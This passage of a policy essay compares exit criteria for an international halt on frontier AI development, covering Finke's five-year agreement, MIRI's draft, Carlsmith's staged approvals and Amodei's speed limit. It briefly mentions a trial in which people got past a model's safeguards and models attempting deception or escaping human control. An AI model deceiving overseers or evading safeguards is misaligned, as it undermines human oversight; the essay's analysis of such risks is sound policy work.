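Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then accept or reject them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke gives the parties the final say so that the organisation can't impose conditions that most of them find too lax or too strict. Any party could also leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

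This protects well against hardening but poorly against erosion. A government that wanted to resume development could reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension, and resume in year five without breaking any promise. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead of all of them. But if the group included both the United States and China, and each had a veto, either could still end the halt.

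### Four other designs

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement: a years-long record of alignment researchers solving problems, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project ready to proceed with caution. World leaders might add progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability.

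The record of solved problems is probably the best idea on this list, because people could examine what researchers had achieved instead of relying on a forecast. But researchers would have to build that record on the models the halt allowed, and Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in more advanced models.

The length of the list is also a problem if every item has to be met. If each had a 70% chance of being met within 20 years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting the first four would be 24%, and the chance of meeting all seven would be 8%. Success on one would probably help with others, so the true figures should be higher, but every added condition still makes a halt harder to lift.

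The Statement on Superintelligence has only two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, though it names nobody to judge them.

Carlsmith would replace the single end point with a series of approvals. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and the restraints would stay in place afterwards. Carlsmith thinks it misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. The standards could also change. For example, the approving body might accept somewhat weaker evidence if unapproved projects were catching up, since waiting would have become more dangerous.

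Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks AI can be built safely, wants its benefits, and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules to pace the frontier. The speed limit is the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days mentioned earlier, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

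A wait of this kind needs no exit criterion because it ends by itself, but it adds little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, the 14-day waits that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. That would be worth having, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and would therefore probably require a deal with China.

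Anthropic's choice of 14 days also gives some idea of how hard it is for a company to wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to investor pressure. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a five-year delay would be enormous, though a binding halt would delay competitors equally.

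The fifth part of Amodei's plan is closer to Carlsmith's approvals. It would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a voluntary version. Companies would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross each one until they met a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

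| Design | What must happen before development resumes | Who decides | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
| MIRI's draft | Conditions still open to debate | The founders, by consensus | The halt continues |
| Finke | The parties accept a new body's conditions, and developers meet them | All the parties | The agreement ends after five years |
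| Carlsmith | Developers meet the standard for the next stage | An approving body | Development stays at the current stage |
| Amodei's speed limit | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency, which can lengthen the wait | The wait ends on time |

The default when the founders disagree may matter more than the exit criteria. Suppose that in year five each of two founders independently has a 20% chance of wanting to resume. If the halt lapses unless both renew it, it has a 64% chance of surviving. If it continues until both agree to end it, it has a 96% chance, ignoring cheating and withdrawals. Treaties with either rule could contain the same safety test. But if the danger had passed, the second rule would be more likely to keep an unnecessary halt going.

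### Why criteria might help a halt last

Exit criteria could give a government a reason to keep to the halt. In the earlier repeated game, the patient government broke the halt after about 8.4 years, when the temptation passed 9. Suppose that governments still keeping to the halt in year ten will share a safe, advanced AI worth 10 to each, and that a government that breaks the halt loses its share. In year eight, the promised share is worth about 8 to the patient government, so it tolerates a temptation of up to 17 instead of 9. The actual temptation is only about 8, and the government waits until year ten.

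The promise of shared AI works much less well if its date keeps moving back. If the shared AI always seems ten years away, it is never worth more than 3.5, and the halt breaks after about 9.6 years. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that criteria help most when governments can see steady progress towards meeting them. If everyone could see that a test was going badly, governments might even abandon the halt sooner.

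Criteria would also make it harder to pretend that an early exit was justified. Under an open-ended halt, a president could resume development and declare it safe, and nobody could cite a clause to show otherwise. If a treaty required a specific result that no laboratory had achieved, the same president would have to admit to leaving early. That admission might influence allies and legislators at home, though a great power could accept the embarrassment and leave anyway.

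Finally, criteria could make governments more willing to join. Finke reports that some people see the lack of consensus on how an agreement would end as a barrier to reaching one. Carlsmith expects a halt to be easier to adopt if it comes with a serious plan for approving further development, but concedes that this isn't obvious. "Shut it all down" is simpler and may be closer to what many members of the coalition believe. Detailed criteria would also force people who want superintelligence eventually and people who never want it to argue before signing. Some might then refuse to sign, but the rest would be less likely to discover later, as the whaling countries did, that they had wanted different things.

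### How criteria could backfire

Companies would aim at whatever the test measured, which could be the wrong thing. Finke describes a 2025 trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When a public challenge opened, several people did so within five days. The system would have counted as safe under a treaty that required only the first result.

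The measure behind OpenAI's common limits has a similar weakness because it relies partly on pre-training loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on the second stage, when companies teach a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit on loss alone and still make its models more capable. Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements, which should help, but a company could look for gaps in those too.

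A fixed date gives lobbyists a target, and Finke expects the approaching deadline to bring together groups that want to influence the renewal. The industry could save its money for the final year instead of campaigning continuously, as it would have to against an open-ended halt. If it had already ordered chips for the restart, it could also complain that renewing the halt would waste that investment.

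Staged approvals rely on evidence that rivals may refuse to share. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety case and keep the company's secrets, as in aviation. The United States and China have no regulator that both would trust to do this. A leak could also help a secret programme catch up, which would shorten how long a halt could last.

Carlsmith considers several ways around this problem. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leader would give up its lead rather than just pause it. They could find more neutral examiners, or have AI check a safety case without revealing its contents. Nobody has shown that any of these would satisfy two hostile governments. The problem is smaller if one country or alliance imposes the halt and excludes its rivals from approvals, but that would concentrate power in a way Carlsmith finds dangerous.

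Very strict criteria could also keep a halt in force for too long. Some advocates want something like a formal proof of safety, or near-unanimity among experts, before development resumes. Carlsmith would instead weigh the benefits of waiting another year against the harms. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold of between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

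Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. Someone who counted only people alive today would end the halt after about 7 years, with the risk at 2.7%. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would wait about 14 years, until the risk was roughly 0.4%. A treaty that required a risk below 0.1% would last 19 years, longer than either would want. Nobody can measure the risk this precisely, so governments couldn't just write Carlsmith's rule into a treaty. But the rule is a good reason to be suspicious of any standard that ignores the harm done by waiting.

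### One halt in its fifth year

In one scenario, the United States and China have kept to a halt for almost five years. Researchers can now catch most attempts at deception by the models that existed when the halt began, but they can't test much stronger ones. A new American president doubts the danger. AI companies are paying for a campaign to resume development, while China's government is content to wait.

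If the halt has no exit criteria, year five is like any other year. Companies tell the president that the research has succeeded, and their opponents cite the same research to argue that it has barely started. The president asks China to agree to resume, and China refuses. Leaving the agreement would be a dramatic step, so the president only threatens to leave, and may win a higher cap on training compute. A president with no interest in AI might do nothing, and the halt would continue whether or not it was still needed.

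With a fixed five-year limit, companies prepare to resume in year four by hiring staff and ordering chips, and each government notices the other's companies doing so. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential election, so the president who decides on renewal may not be the one who signed. That president can end the halt without breaking the treaty by declining to renew it. Both countries can then start large training runs within weeks, with better chips than they had before. This is a good outcome if the research is sufficient and a very dangerous one if it isn't. If the treaty followed Finke's plan, the president would at least have to reject a published set of safety conditions first, and Congress could ask why.

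With staged approvals, the countries may have allowed one or two modest increases in capability by year five. Companies have new products to sell and hope for another approval soon, so they have less reason to attack the whole system. Researchers have also been able to study slightly stronger models, which is the best available answer to the problem of testing models that nobody is allowed to build. The easiest option for the president is to press the approving body to be less strict. This would attract less attention than a withdrawal, and might do as much harm over several rounds.

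The first approval might also never happen. If American companies won't show their methods to Chinese examiners, the staged halt has no workable exit. If approvals go ahead, each one makes cheating more tempting, because a secret project can start from a stronger model. The incentive to cheat may therefore grow faster under staged approvals than under a complete stop.

Of the three, staged approvals seem most likely to keep some restraint in place past year five, provided the two governments can work out how to share evidence. But the restraint would be looser than a complete stop. Someone who thinks any model stronger than today's could be catastrophic would regard the first approval as the end of the halt.

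### Agreeing on a procedure before its content

The best argument for leaving criteria open is that nobody yet knows the right test. Finke thinks American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now, would give many contradictory answers with no clear majority. A test written now might also suit today's models but be of little use for a different kind of AI invented later. A test that was too weak would entitle governments to resume before it was safe. They could also be stuck for decades with one that was too strict or relied on events outside their control, as California has been with its unmet condition on nuclear waste.

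Finke replies that governments can agree on how to choose the test before they know what it will be. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries worried about the ozone layer promised to do research but accepted no binding cuts in emissions. Two years later, they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order for AI, which moves much faster. The limits would apply from the first day, and governments would add the conditions for relaxing them later.

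The ozone agreement was an easier case, though, because scientists could measure ozone with instruments and industry developed substitutes for the worst chemicals. AI safety experts have nothing comparable to measure. The International Whaling Commission is a more discouraging example, because its scientists produced a method for setting safe catches and its members still didn't use it.

To be useful, a procedure would therefore have to specify who proposes the criteria, by what date, how large a majority must accept them, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. A committee and a promise to consider its advice would not be enough. The founders in MIRI's draft could, for example, promise to publish draft criteria before the second of its three-yearly review conferences, in year six, and to vote on them with written reasons. This would leave the scientific questions open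 while giving companies and voters a process they could follow.

Either founder could still vote no, but it would have to explain its vote. A government that wanted to resume too early or wait too long would find explaining itself harder than staying silent.
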